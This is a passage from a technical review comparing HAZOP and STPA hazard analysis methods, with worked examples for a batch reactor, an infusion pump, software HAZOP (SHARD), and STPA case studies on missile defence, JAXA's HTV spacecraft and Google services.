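| Given | More, less, reverse, other than | Computer opens the water valve to too low a setting ("less") | Only if the command differs from the intended one |
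| Too early, too late or out of order | Early, late, before, after | Computer opens the water valve after the catalyst valve | Closely |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Less, more | Signal to the water valve ends too soon ("less") | Closely, if the team uses duration as a parameter |

A HAZOP team can apply guide words to commands as well as to flows and temperatures. In an exercise on another batch reactor, the University of Michigan (2021) lists closing an oil inlet valve as a parameter alongside level, pressure and composition. A team that did this for every valve on the small reactor would produce much of the UCA table.

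Some HAZOP guide words have no equivalent among STPA's unsafe control action (UCA) types. "As well as" can lead a team to consider water in the catalyst, and "reverse" can lead it to consider flow in the wrong direction. The UCA types don't cover these events because they aren't control actions. STPA analysts can still include them in a loss scenario, but they have to think of them without a prompt from the UCA types.

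The most important mismatch is in the "given" row. A deviation is always a departure from what the designers intended, but a UCA need not be, because the computer may give a dangerous command at exactly the moment its designers chose.

### Where the analysts start and what they look at

A HAZOP team starts with a deviation, partway through the sequence of events in an accident, and works outwards to its causes and consequences. *Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems* (Németh and Cameron, 2018) describes a deviation as a difference between a stream's intended and delivered states, such as its pressure or flow. STPA analysts start with the losses at the end of the sequence and work back to the commands that could lead to them.

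The methods also use different drawings. As Grattan (2022) points out in *Using the STAMP Systems-Based Approach to Identify Hazards*, STPA analysts work from a control structure instead of the hardware on a P&ID. The gearbox and the cooling-water valve might be on different P&IDs, and neither would show that a signal from the gearbox could freeze the valve, because that connection existed only in the program. On a control structure, both have lines to the same computer, which at least gives the analysts a reason to ask how the computer handles them together. But a control structure usually leaves out the pipe through which the reacting mixture could flow back to the catalyst vessel.

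A UCA must include context, but a HAZOP deviation need not. "Less flow" is a complete deviation even without specifying whether there is catalyst in the reactor. A team working stage by stage will supply the context, but a team that treats the batch plant like a continuous one may not.

STPA analysts also examine feedback more systematically. HAZOP teams usually consider a false reading as one possible cause of a deviation. STPA analysts list the information each controller needs and check whether anything measures it, so they can notice that a sensor is missing. For example, Leveson and Stephanopoulos report that the tower that overfilled at the Texas City refinery had no sensors above the maximum permitted liquid level. The operators could not see how dangerous the level had become. A HAZOP team could also have found the missing sensors by considering "more level" and asking how an operator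 would know about it.

### Can a HAZOP find a flaw in the intent?

Critics of HAZOP argue that a team looking only for departures from the design intent cannot discover that the intent itself is dangerous. Leveson and Stephanopoulos attribute the problem with the reactor's software to a lack of the right safety constraints, which the software could not deviate from because nobody had written them.

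What a HAZOP finds depends heavily on how the team words the intent. In the HAZOP example, water has to flow from before the catalyst enters until the reactor has cooled. A program that shuts the water off at the end of dosing violates that intent, and the team will find the problem using the guide word "before". If the team had instead copied the intent from the program's specification, as "supply water during dosing", the same shutdown would satisfy the intent and no guide word would apply to it.

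A HAZOP can find flaws in the intent if the team questions it. Kletz recommended such questioning after the accident. The team should ask exactly what the computer will do for every deviation, including a loss of power or of a signal. If the answer is dangerous, the team should consider giving the computer different instructions or adding an independent back-up. Teams can also invent guide words, such as "frozen" for a control that stops responding.

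But this reply is about what good engineers can do during a HAZOP, while the criticism is about what the procedure leads ordinary teams to do. A team can fill in every row of a worksheet without asking whether the intended behaviour is safe. STPA analysts have to ask when a command would be dangerous to fill in the "given" column, although they may answer badly. This gives STPA a modest advantage, but a HAZOP leader can get much of it by following Kletz's advice. A team that follows it for every command is doing something close to the third step of an STPA.

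### Does STPA find everything that other methods find?

In a chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson wrote that the causes found with STPA "are a superset of those identified by other techniques". If so, a company that had done a thorough STPA would find no new causes by doing a HAZOP.

The theoretical argument for this is that STAMP covers more kinds of accident. In an analysis of a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, Leveson describes the chain-of-events model as "one subcase" of STAMP. Any failure or deviation that a HAZOP team might record can therefore appear in a loss scenario. Thomas's teaching diagram of the control loop includes component failures, outside disturbances and a "process input missing or wrong".

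An STPA can include any cause that a HAZOP can, but the analysts may still not think of it. STPA's prompt "process input missing or wrong" covers the wrong chemical, a contaminated catalyst and a missing ingredient, while a HAZOP team has a separate prompt for each and applies them one pipe at a time. For hazards of this kind, HAZOP seems more likely to help analysts think of the cause.

The hazards analysts find also depend on where they draw the system's boundary. Pasman and Rogers expect a systems approach to produce a complete list in principle, but note that a narrower boundary leaves out more external threats. If the reactor study's boundary had excluded the gearbox, the analysts might have missed its alarm.

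The Moerdijk explosion shows a limit that both methods share. Leveson gives the sequence:

1. Staff were restarting the plant after replacing the catalyst pellets, and warmed the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene.
2. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas, which raised the pressure.
3. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas.
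4. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and a reactor exploded.

STPA is well suited to the third step, because closing the outlet was a command that worked as designed and was dangerous when gas was building up. In the second step, however, everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. STPA analysts who shared the belief would have had little reason to expect a runaway reaction. A HAZOP team might have applied "other than" to the catalyst and asked whether it was still the one used in the tests, but that question is easier to think of in hindsight.

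Leveson suggests that the company could have monitored the catalyst for changes, using the assumptions in the original hazard analysis as a guide. This is good advice, but it only works if somebody writes those assumptions down.

The superset claim also needs evidence from trials, preferably against HAZOP. None of the eight comparisons that Thomas lists in the reactor tutorial names HAZOP, and most are with fault trees or FMEA. Leveson now calls HAZOP "very powerful", says that there have been very few scientific comparisons with it, and accepts that STPA may benefit from additions specific to the process industries. Her comments are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the superset claim. It seems safer to say that STPA can accommodate everything a HAZOP team finds, and that its prompts are better than HAZOP's for some hazards and worse for others.

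### Baybutt's criticisms

Some of the sharpest criticism of HAZOP comes from people who use it. *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, a summary by the consultancy Primatech, condenses Baybutt's 2015 critique into twelve weaknesses. Primatech sells HAZOP training and software, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating them.

Several of Baybutt's points concern the deviation model:

- A node can have many aspects of intent, and it is difficult to identify them all.
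- The guide words have limits, and important deviations can be hard to identify.
- Teams have trouble with deviations that occur together or repeatedly.
- Teams get little guidance on how to find the causes of a deviation.

Other criticisms of HAZOP concern the people doing the study. According to Primatech, the method's apparent structure gives a false sense of security. In their summary of the critique, Pasman and Rogers mention complacency, neglected afterthoughts and loss of focus in long studies. Németh and Cameron cite Baybutt as showing that many of these concerns are decades old.

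These criticisms don't all favour STPA. Its analysts don't need to list every aspect of intent, and they can use context tables to consider several conditions together. But they can also become tired or complacent, and their four-column tables may give them as false a sense of security as a HAZOP worksheet, particularly if someone has told them that the four types are complete. Baybutt also lists chemical reactivity as a difficulty for HAZOP teams. STPA's analysis of commands does not replace knowledge of the chemistry either, as Moerdijk shows.

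Baybutt wrote about methods like STPA in a 2021 paper that Primatech lists as *On the need for system-theoretic hazard analysis in the process industries*. By then, contributors to the process industries' own journals were discussing whether the industries needed such methods.

### Operators, managers and regulators

Operators appear in a HAZOP as causes of deviations, as safeguards and, in a study of a procedure, as the people who carry out each step. The safeguard role is the easiest to get wrong. Kletz describes a power failure after which a computer printed a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed that the operator would immediately press a button to shut the plant down, but the operator watched the list print and wondered what to do. Kletz did not blame the operator, because people who receive too much information at once may do nothing.

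STPA gives analysts more reason than HAZOP to consider what the operator believes. Leveson and Stephanopoulos argue that someone who supervises an automatic controller needs to understand accurately how both the controller and the plant behave. In the reactor accident, the operators needed to know that a gearbox alarm also held the cooling water flow constant. If they didn't know this, checking the oil first was sensible. An entry such as "operator responds to alarm" in a HAZOP's safeguards column would have hidden this problem, because the operators did respond.

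A HAZOP has no node for managers or regulators because they do not appear on a P&ID, though the team may still recommend better training or maintenance. *An STPA Primer* also classes HAZOP among the methods that assume direct causes, so a team can easily miss indirect influences such as pressure to save money.

STPA treats managers and regulators as controllers with their own commands and feedback. Leveson uses a control structure to explain decisions at Moerdijk made well above the level of the equipment. Managers let operators without enough experience write the start-up instructions, which no safety expert reviewed. Regulators relied on companies to identify their own shortcomings. The regulators' annual inspections mainly checked that the right documents existed, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

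This is a clear advantage in principle, but Leveson was analysing an accident that had already happened. Before an accident, almost any analyst could write that "the regulator does not notice a violation", and a plant's designers could do little about it. The approach seems most useful where the people who commission the study can change the decision being analysed. For example, the managers of the small reactor could require a flow test before anyone gives permission to restart.

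### Choosing a method

**The stage of the design** often determines which method to use. A full HAZOP needs detailed drawings. Before those exist, analysts can begin STPA by drawing a rough control structure and using it to decide what the computer must measure and what it must never do. Once the drawings are almost final, a HAZOP team can examine details that an early STPA left out. STPA still works at that stage, but Leveson notes that there will be fewer ways to remove the problems it finds.

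The choice also depends on the kind of hazard. HAZOP is the natural choice when the main dangers are leaks, blockages, contamination and reverse flow, and the controls are simple. STPA is likely to be more useful when the main dangers come from automatic modes, several controllers acting on the same equipment, or operators who may misunderstand the automation. A plant that runs largely on software but contains toxic chemicals has both kinds of danger.

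The choice also depends on who will do the work. A good HAZOP leader is probably a better choice than someone attempting STPA for the first time. Leveson complains that inexperienced teams have spoiled many published comparisons by doing the STPA badly. HAZOP takes a lot of work even with skilled people. Pasman and Rogers estimate one to eight weeks for a team of at least five, depending on the size of the plant.

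Legal requirements may determine which method a company uses, regardless of the technical arguments. Regulators commonly accept HAZOP, according to Primatech. The OSHA rule, for example, lists HAZOP but not STPA. If a permit or contract specifies a HAZOP, the company can add an STPA but cannot substitute it for the HAZOP.

Using both methods makes sense when a serious accident could start in either the equipment or the controls, as it could on the small reactor. The team could begin with a short STPA of the computer, the operator and anyone who can open or close valves by hand, and use it to write the first requirements for the program. Later, the HAZOP team would bring those requirements, the control structure and the P&IDs to its meetings. When it found a physical deviation, such as reverse flow in the catalyst line, it would tell the STPA analysts, who would check which commands were dangerous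 under that condition. They might find that the computer must not open the catalyst valve while the reactor is at a higher pressure than the supply vessel, a rule missing from the original UCA table.

A company that can afford only a HAZOP can add a column to the worksheet for how the computer will respond to each deviation at each stage of the batch. Someone who knows the program has to fill it in. For the reactor Kletz described, the entry for low oil in the gearbox would have been "leaves the cooling water as it is".

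## HAZOP applied to software and programmable control

A HAZOP team can learn what a program does to the plant by asking how the computer will respond to each deviation. To find out how the program itself could go wrong, the team has to examine the program's design, which it can't divide into sections of pipe as it would a plant's design.

### What takes the place of a pipe

The first edition of IEC 61882, from 2001, already allowed for this. IEC defined a part (a node) as either physical or logical and counted data and software as "material". A message carrying a valve setting can therefore be a node, just like a pipe carrying water. These examples are for the small reactor:

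| Drawing | Node | Intent | Parameters | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piping diagram | A pipe | Carry 200 to 250 litres of water a minute | Flow, temperature, pressure, composition | Less flow |
| Data-flow diagram | One item of data passing between two parts of the program | Report the water flow every second, in litres a minute | Value, timing, format | The figure is in litres a second |
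| State machine (a program's modes and the events that switch it between them) | One change of mode | When the full dose has entered, close the catalyst valve and go from "dosing" to "reacting" | Event, condition, action, next mode | The mode changes but the valve stays open |
| Message sequence | One message or a short exchange | Open the water valve, wait for confirmation of flow, then open the catalyst valve | Presence, order, content | The confirmation arrives before any water does |

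The intent has to include how the data travels, because the same missing message can have different effects. Pumfrey's doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (University of York, 1999), compares two arrangements. In a "pool", the receiver reads the latest stored value whenever it needs one, so if the sender stops, the receiver carries on with old data. In a "channel", the receiver waits for each new value, so it stops too. If the reactor's flow meter stopped sending, a program reading from a pool might keep the catalyst valve open because of a reading from before the water failed, while a program reading from a channel would stop and wait for the next reading.

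The team must also decide how finely to divide the data. One arrow on a drawing might carry the speed, direction and start signal for a lift motor. Pumfrey recommends examining these separately, because a lift that moves too fast is a different problem from one that moves the wrong way.

### From checklists to SHARD

ICI, where HAZOP began, also had an early method for computers, called CHAZOP (computer HAZOP). It was a checklist based on the company's incident records, with questions about things such as the power supply. From 1988 ICI used it for every new programmable controller on its sites. A checklist is good for catching faults that have happened before, but Pumfrey considered this one too general for analysing a program. IEC's 2001 standard rejects the name HAZOP for checklists.

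In the early 1990s, several people proposed methods closer to an ordinary HAZOP. Earthy suggested in 1992 that teams examine the connections between the processor, storage and other devices, and then the data-flow diagrams, but proposed no guide words. Burns and Pitblado recommended three studies: one of the plant, one of the computer using "no", "more", "less" and "wrong", and one of the operators' information and actions. Pumfrey complains that they did not make clear whether the second study covered signals inside the computer or only those entering or leaving it.

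Chudleigh and Catmur also published a proposal in 1992. The version Chudleigh described for the consultancy Cambridge Consultants was more specific than the others. It used data-flow diagrams, listed which guide words went with which parameters, and covered the processing steps as well as the data passing between them.

The UK Ministry of Defence then drafted a safety standard, 00-56, under which it could require contractors to carry out a HAZOP. No suitable guide existed for military computer systems, so the ministry formed a panel from industry and hired Cambridge Consultants to write one. The guide became Defence Standard 00-58, first issued in full in 1996 and revised as *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000). Redmill, Chudleigh and Catmur expanded on the standard in *System Safety: HAZOP and Software HAZOP* (1999).

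Meanwhile, researchers at York were developing SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) and commenting on drafts of the standard. McDermid and colleagues reported the early trials in a 1995 conference paper. SHARD treats each message as a service that delivers a certain value at a certain time. The message can fail to arrive (omission), arrive when it should not (commission), arrive early or late, or have the wrong value.

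The researchers took these categories from studies of how computers fail. At first they split wrong values into "coarse" ones, which the receiver could detect, and "subtle" ones, which it could not. They later moved detection into a separate column, because late and missing messages can also be detectable or undetectable. They also tried special guide words for each type of data, but a team that used them spent so much time revising the list that the researchers went back to a few general words. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) later adapted HAZOP's guide words for machine learning.

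The UK Ministry of Defence retired Defence Standard 00-58 on 17 December 2004, the date of a new edition of 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2004). According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, that edition moved from prescribing processes to setting goals. The ministry has since revised 00-56, with guidance dated October 2023, and has a separate standard, 00-055, for the safety of programmable elements. IEC 61882 is still in force but is not specific to software. SHARD is a published method, so a company can use it without a standard that names it, but may have to justify the choice to a customer who asked for a HAZOP.

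### An infusion pump's dose-rate message

Suppose a pump is giving a patient 20 mL of a drug solution an hour. The solution contains 1 mg of the drug per mL, so the patient gets 20 mg an hour. A nurse is about to change to a bag of solution that is four times as concentrated, so the pump must run at 5 mL an hour to give the same dose.

The nurse stops the pump, connects the new bag, types the new rate and confirms it. The control panel should then send the message "5 mL/h" to the motor controller once, within one second. The motor controller stores the rate and uses it when the nurse presses start. If it has not received a new rate, it uses the old one.

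| Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Detection | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: no message | Loose connector between the panel and the motor controller | Pump restarts at 20 mL/h and gives 80 mg an hour, four times the dose | Panel receives no acknowledgement | Motor controller must erase the old rate whenever the pump stops, and must not start without a new one |
| Commission: unwanted message | Panel resends an old message after the nurse has stopped the treatment, and the motor controller treats it as an order to run | Patient receives a drug that the nurse has stopped | Motor runs although nobody has pressed start | A rate message must never start the motor |
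| Early: message arrives before the bag change | Panel sends the rate as the nurse types it, while the old bag is still running | Patient gets 5 mg an hour, a quarter of the dose | None, because 5 mL/h is a normal rate | Panel must not send the rate until the nurse has confirmed both the rate and the new bag |
| Late: message arrives after the pump starts | Message waits while the panel updates its display | Patient gets four times the dose until the message arrives | No acknowledgement within one second | Panel must block the start button and sound an alarm until the motor controller acknowledges the new rate |
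| Plainly wrong value: 50 mL/h | Program misplaces the decimal point | Patient gets 200 mg an hour, ten times the dose | Rate exceeds the limit for this drug | Motor controller must reject rates above the drug's limit, here 10 mL/h |
| Subtly wrong value: 5.5 mL/h | Panel applies a correction meant for a different tube | Patient gets 22 mg an hour, 10% too much | Limit check does not detect it; comparison with the confirmed rate does | Motor controller must send back the rate it will use, and the pump must not start unless this matches the rate the nurse confirmed |

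The motor controller can easily detect that a rate of 50 mL/h is wrong only if it has a limit for each drug and data identifying the drug in the bag. Another drug might need that rate, so without this information, an erroneous 50 would be as hard to detect as 5.5.

A checksum, a number that the sender calculates from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption, would not help with the 5.5, because the panel would calculate a valid checksum for the wrong rate. Sending the rate back for comparison catches this error, but it does not catch a nurse typing 5.5 by mistake or a motor running faster than the commanded speed. Detecting the motor fault would require a separate measurement of the flow.

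An analyst can look for more causes with three prompts that Pumfrey adapts from fault trees. The message may fail because of a fault in the connection or the part that sends it, because the sender gets bad input, or because something controls the sender incorrectly. For the omission, possible causes are a broken connector, a keypad that does not register the nurse's typing, and an operating system that never runs the task that sends messages.

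The team can test the requirements by, for example, unplugging the connector before confirming the rate and checking that the pump does not start. But a pump that does not start can also harm a patient who cannot go without the drug for long, so the team might add an alarm or a spare pump.

### What analysts have found

**Aircraft, vehicles and weapons.** The York researchers tried SHARD on several systems, mostly with companies in the British Aerospace group. In one trial, a team of five studied an avionics unit that handled testing and maintenance data. In two days they covered only seven data flows, partly because some members could not read the design notation and nobody in the room could answer many of the questions. They confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had missed. For those seven flows, they also found every safety-related failure listed in the earlier analysis,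 although some of the team had helped write it.

Two researchers spent about 300 hours on a computer-assisted braking system and examined 73 deviations in nine main data flows. They found serious flaws and changed the design during the study, so they had to repeat much of the analysis. They had planned to leave the hardware and operating system to other specialists, but could not, because the timing of the program determined which of the system's three sets of processors was in control.

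Another study examined an interlock meant to stop two missile launchers on a frigate from firing at the same time, in case the missiles' paths crossed above the ship. Early in the first meeting, participants identified concerns about the backup data link and how hardware failures affected the switch to it. The company's engineers already suspected problems in these areas, but Pumfrey, who led the meeting, had known nothing about the system beforehand.

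In a trial at British Aerospace Airbus, SHARD revealed a problem that the project team had found only when it tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redesign. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the comparison. He gives more weight to the finding that SHARD cost about as much as other methods.

These trials show that engineers can use SHARD on real designs and find real problems, but not that it finds more problems than other methods. Pumfrey helped to develop SHARD, and by 1999 no company had used it in earnest on a live project.

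*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes a study of software for a Korean reactor protection system, which shuts down a reactor when a measurement reaches a dangerous level. The analysts followed an approach by Lawrence that replaces physical parameters with software qualities such as accuracy, capacity and robustness. Each quality has its own guide phrases, such as "within range, but wrong" for the accuracy of a sensor reading.

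The analysts had 20 questions to ask about each of 19 modules that could prevent a necessary trip. That makes 380 questions, most of them with several possible causes to discuss. In the module that trips the reactor when too little coolant flows, they found faults in the logic itself:

- The warning that should come before a trip cancelled itself every time it came on.
- The program used a reading from 19 steps earlier, which defeated a feature meant to keep the trip signal steady and could make the trip malfunction.
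- A badly chosen counter setting could keep the trip signal on permanently or delay a necessary trip.

They then drew fault trees for the most critical modules, and in one of them found that a trip signal could switch on and off repeatedly when it should have stayed on. An automated proof tool had missed this. Such a tool can check a design thoroughly, but only against the properties that engineers give it. The analysts thought that HAZOP could find such a fault in a small diagram, but that locating a fault precisely needed a fault tree.

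IEC's 2001 standard includes a worked example for automatic train protection. A more recent example is a two-armed robot that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patients themselves because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) extends SHARD's guide words from messages to physical actions. "Commission" can mean that the robot moves without a command, and "value" can mean that it pushes too hard.

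Stefanakos and colleagues also used STPA. They found that many hazards came from actions taken at the wrong time or from people misunderstanding the robot's state, rather than from broken parts. The robot is still a research prototype, so there are no records of clinical use that could reveal any hazards they missed.

### Too many combinations

Applying five guide words to an exchange of ten messages gives 50 deviations. If the team also considers two messages going wrong together, it has 1,125 pairs of deviations to add, and more if it allows for different operating modes.

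Pumfrey reduces the work mainly by starting with the outputs and working back. Software can only cause harm through its outputs, so if an output cannot contribute to a hazard, the analysts need not spend long on data that affects only that output. Defence Standard 00-58 recommended starting with the inputs, which can mean tracing a fault through the whole program only to find that it does no harm.

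This shortcut is not completely safe. A faulty report on how often the infusion pump is used might seem harmless, but if the program that produces it keeps the processor busy, the dose-rate message may be late. Before ignoring an output, the analysts need to know what resources its program shares with the rest of the system.

Using fewer people for the details also helps. After the avionics trial, Pumfrey recommended a full team for the overall design and one or two analysts for the lower levels, where much of the work is repetitive. In the braking study, two researchers made much better progress together than either did alone, because a person working alone tended to run out of ideas or get lost in details.

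### Faults that cross from one node to another

A fault can change form as it moves through a program. Suppose a sensor stops sending readings. The next part of the program has nothing new to store, so the part after that calculates a control signal from old data. The arithmetic is correct, but the omission has become a subtly wrong value.

SHARD analysts therefore record the immediate effect of each deviation and link it to the next node. Written tables alone may not be enough to keep track of these links. The avionics team began to lose track of its results after only seven flows, so it drew diagrams on a whiteboard. Fault trees can serve the same purpose, as in the Korean study. For complicated exchanges, Pumfrey found it simpler to describe out-of-order messages as omissions and commissions than as a mixture of early and late messages.

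The links are also hard to follow if the analysts do not keep to one fixed version of the design. In the braking study, the researchers treated the changes they wanted as already made, so their analysis matched no version of the system. Even a consistent analysis is useful only if the programmers build what the drawings show.

### Correct software with a wrong requirement

In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. To prevent the brakes from working in the air, the designers had set conditions for deciding that the aircraft had landed. Reverse thrust required weight on both main wheels. The air brakes and wheel brakes required either fast-spinning wheels or weight on both main wheels at low altitude. At first the landing met none of these conditions, so the computers, working as specified, delayed the braking. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people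 died.

As with the reactor's cooling water, a HAZOP team that copied the intent from the program's specification would have found no deviation. If the team had written the intent as "allow braking whenever the aircraft has landed", the missing brake signal would have been an omission. To catch this kind of mistake, SHARD includes a step before any guide words are used, in which the analysts check whether the intended behaviour is safe, judging it by the purpose of the whole system rather than the software specification.

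This check depends on who takes part. A programmer can confirm that the code follows the landing conditions, but a pilot is more likely to know that an aircraft can touch down on one wheel first, or that its wheels may slide on a wet runway without spinning up. Burns and Pitblado get this knowledge from separate studies of the plant and its operators, done before or alongside the study of the computer. The analysts of the X-ray robot got it by working out the procedure with radiographers and people with spinal injuries before applying SHARD.

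## STPA applied to software-controlled and automated systems

The Warsaw accident came from one wrong requirement inside one aircraft. A similar mistake can arise between systems when each works correctly but nobody has worked out how they should behave together. Engineers have used STPA to look for such mistakes in a missile-defence network, a spacecraft and Google's online services. Many of the best-known accounts come from the method's developers or from organisations that had already adopted it, so it matters who did each analysis and what they compared it with.

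### Joining weapons that were built separately

In the early 2000s, the US Missile Defense Agency was linking radars, ship-based sensors, command centres and interceptor missiles into a single Ballistic Missile Defense System. Each part had its own safety programme, but connecting them could create new dangers. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the agency used an early form of STPA to assess the risk that remained in the combined system.

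The work began when the agency already had a list of hazards and could no longer change the design easily, so the analysts concentrated on causes. They drew a control structure from interface documents and user manuals, and filled in a worksheet for each command. Then they searched the requirements, designs and test records for anything that would prevent the dangerous cases.

Pereira and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional interceptor system and the hazard of an accidental launch. The launch station accepts firing instructions only after it receives a "fire enable" command from the fire-control computer. The computer should send that command only if an operator has declared "weapons free" and the system is tracking at least one active target.

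| Fire enable command | Could it contribute to an accidental launch? |
|---|---|
| Not given | No. The launch station rejects all firing instructions, which is bad for defence but does not launch anything |
| Given when it should not be | Yes, in combination with other wrong or mistimed commands |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Not if late. If early, or if it arrives after the "fire disable" command that should have followed it, the station may be ready to fire when nobody intends it |
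| Stopped too soon | Not applicable, because the command is a single message |

(The 2006 list of types did not yet include commands that continue too long.)

The analysts found two ways the computer could send the command wrongly. One involves the rules for when a tracked object stops being active, such as after a certain time without radar contact. Operators choose these rules, and if they switch them all off, old tracks stay active indefinitely. An accidental "weapons free" would then enable firing with no threat in the sky.

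The other involves the periodic tests that crews run with a simulator in place of a missile. The launch station reports to the fire-control computer which one is connected. For a moment after someone switches from the simulator to a live missile, the computer still has the old information, so a command meant for the test could go to a live launch station.

In both cases, every component works as its designers intended. A fault tree could include either case only if the analyst had already thought of it.

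For the real system, the agency used the results to decide which risks to accept and how to reduce others. Pereira and colleagues don't report how many people did the work, how long it took or how many problems they found. Nobody analysed the combined system with a second method for comparison. The paper also may not be independent of Leveson, who developed STPA. Lee was president of the consultancy that helped with the assessment, and in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) Leveson names Lee first among the engineers who taught her system safety.

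Pereira and colleagues consider it an advantage that analysts know they have finished once they have examined every command. This stopping rule is useful for managing the work, but it cannot reveal a controller missing from the diagram.

### What a spacecraft's fault tree left out

Japan's space agency, JAXA, used fault trees to analyse the hazards of the HTV, an unmanned craft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. After the HTV's first flight in 2009, a team from MIT, JAXA and the contractor Japan Manned Space Systems, including Leveson and Thomas, tried STPA on it. *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, by Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, concentrates on the few minutes in which astronauts catch the craft with a robotic arm.

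The HTV stops 10 metres below the station. The astronauts switch off its thrusters, because otherwise it would treat the touch of the arm as a disturbance and fire the thrusters to correct its position. It then drifts, and the astronauts have 99 seconds to catch it. If they run out of time or it leaves the capture zone, they must switch the thrusters back on to keep it from hitting the station.

The team identified eight kinds of hazardous behaviour during the capture and worked through one in detail, in which the craft drifts out of the zone and the astronauts reactivate it too late or not at all. The existing fault tree included five kinds of cause for this, including equipment failures, a lost command and a knock from the robotic arm. The STPA included all five and nine more. For example, the video could freeze and show the craft in place after it had drifted away. Ground controllers with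 old information could also tell the astronauts to go ahead with the capture when they should abort it.

The total of nine includes two items twice. A frozen picture and a false report that the thrusters are on each appear once as a cause of the astronauts' mistaken belief and again as a fault in the feedback.

The fault tree was also only part of the safety work on the HTV. NASA and JAXA had carried out a separate analysis of their joint operations and used it to write flight rules, which include the 99-second limit. Somebody had evidently thought about astronauts acting too late, even if the fault tree did not include it. Comparing the STPA with all of the two agencies' safety work on the HTV would have been fairer.

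Ishimatsu and colleagues report that the HTV's design and procedures already dealt with the additional causes, but they write in their conclusion that they still need to confirm this. They mention no change to the spacecraft. Their main practical suggestion is to document the additional causes so that engineers who later update the HTV do not remove a protection without realising what it is for. This is useful, but less so than discovering an unprotected hazard.

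Unlike the missile-defence assessment, the study included a comparison, but the comparison was not controlled. A controlled experiment would have given two similar teams the same documents and the same amount of time. Ishimatsu and colleagues do not say whether the STPA analysts had already seen the fault tree. They also set out to compare the resources each method needed, but do not report the hours spent on either. A fuller account by largely the same team, *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014), again reports that the STPA covered everything in the fault tree and more.

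Japanese engineers have continued to use STPA. In *Comprehensive Safety Design for Time-critical HTV-X Automated Docking Operations*, Tsujita, Kozawa and colleagues (2023) chose it for the HTV's successor, which is meant to dock automatically, because the spacecraft and the docking system are each complex and have to work properly together. However, in *Application of STAMP/STPA to Automatic Control System in Safety Analysis*, Michiura, of Japan Manned Space Systems, reports a blind spot in the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) when analysts apply them to complicated automatic control systems.

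### Feedback that nobody had checked

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, started using STPA in 2020. The losses they try to prevent are mostly outages, lost data and privacy breaches, but the procedure is the same as for a chemical plant.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes an outage in 2021. Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far below the service's actual usage, so it calculated a new quota that was much too small. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could step in if the number was wrong, but it didn't notify anyone that a cut was pending. When the cut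 took effect, the service lost resources it needed, and a major outage followed.

In the UCA, the rightsizer reduces a quota below what the service needs. The rightsizer's calculation was sound. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to how it adjusted quotas and much less to the several data collectors and complicated arithmetic that produced its usage figures. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google's engineers often understand feedback less well than commands.

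The waiting period looked like an adequate safeguard on paper, but people had no reason to act during the weeks it gave them. It also shows why it is useful to define a hazard as a state of the system, as STPA does. The plant in the reactor example might have minutes between losing its cooling water and releasing its contents, but Google's system was in a hazardous state for weeks, and an alert at any point in that time would have been enough to prevent the loss.

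Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not make clear whether the engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage, so the example may show only that STPA can explain an outage in hindsight.

A more recent case is better evidence, because the engineers found the problem before it did any harm. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe a system that puts road closures on Google Maps. An outside organisation regularly sends a complete list, or snapshot, of closed roads. A program compares each snapshot with the previous one and sends commands to add or remove closures on the map. The analysts asked how the program might fail to add a closure that was missing from the map, and found this sequence:

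| Snapshot | Roads listed as closed | Command | Roads closed on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-95, 14th Street | – | I-95, 14th Street |
| 2 | I-95, 14th Street, 25th Street | Add 25th Street, but the command has no effect | I-95, 14th Street |
| 3 | 14th Street, 25th Street | Remove I-95 | 14th Street |

In the third row, 25th Street is on both the old list and the new one, so the program finds no difference and sends no command. It will never try again, and drivers will continue to see the closed road as open. In the program's process model, the map always matched the last snapshot, and nothing checked whether this was true. The engineers added feedback from the map so that the program could compare the new list with the closures drivers see.

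Klein and colleagues stress that no component failed. This slightly overstates the case, since something has to go wrong with the first command to add 25th Street. But their point still holds, because large computer systems normally lose an occasional command, and the design turned a brief fault into a permanent one.

An analyst using SHARD would have had a good chance of finding the same flaw, because applying "omission" to the command to add a closure leads them to ask what happens next. The case shows that STPA can find a real flaw early, but not that STPA was necessary, because Google's engineers did not try another method on the design.

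Across all its analyses, Google has found "hundreds of scenarios" that could have affected its services in some way, according to Falzone and Treynor Sloss. They do not say how many were serious, how many the engineers already knew about, or whether outages became less frequent in the systems they analysed. Google's reports are independent of the MIT group in the sense that Google did not invent STPA, but the people who write them also run the analyses and teach the method within the company.

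### Time and training

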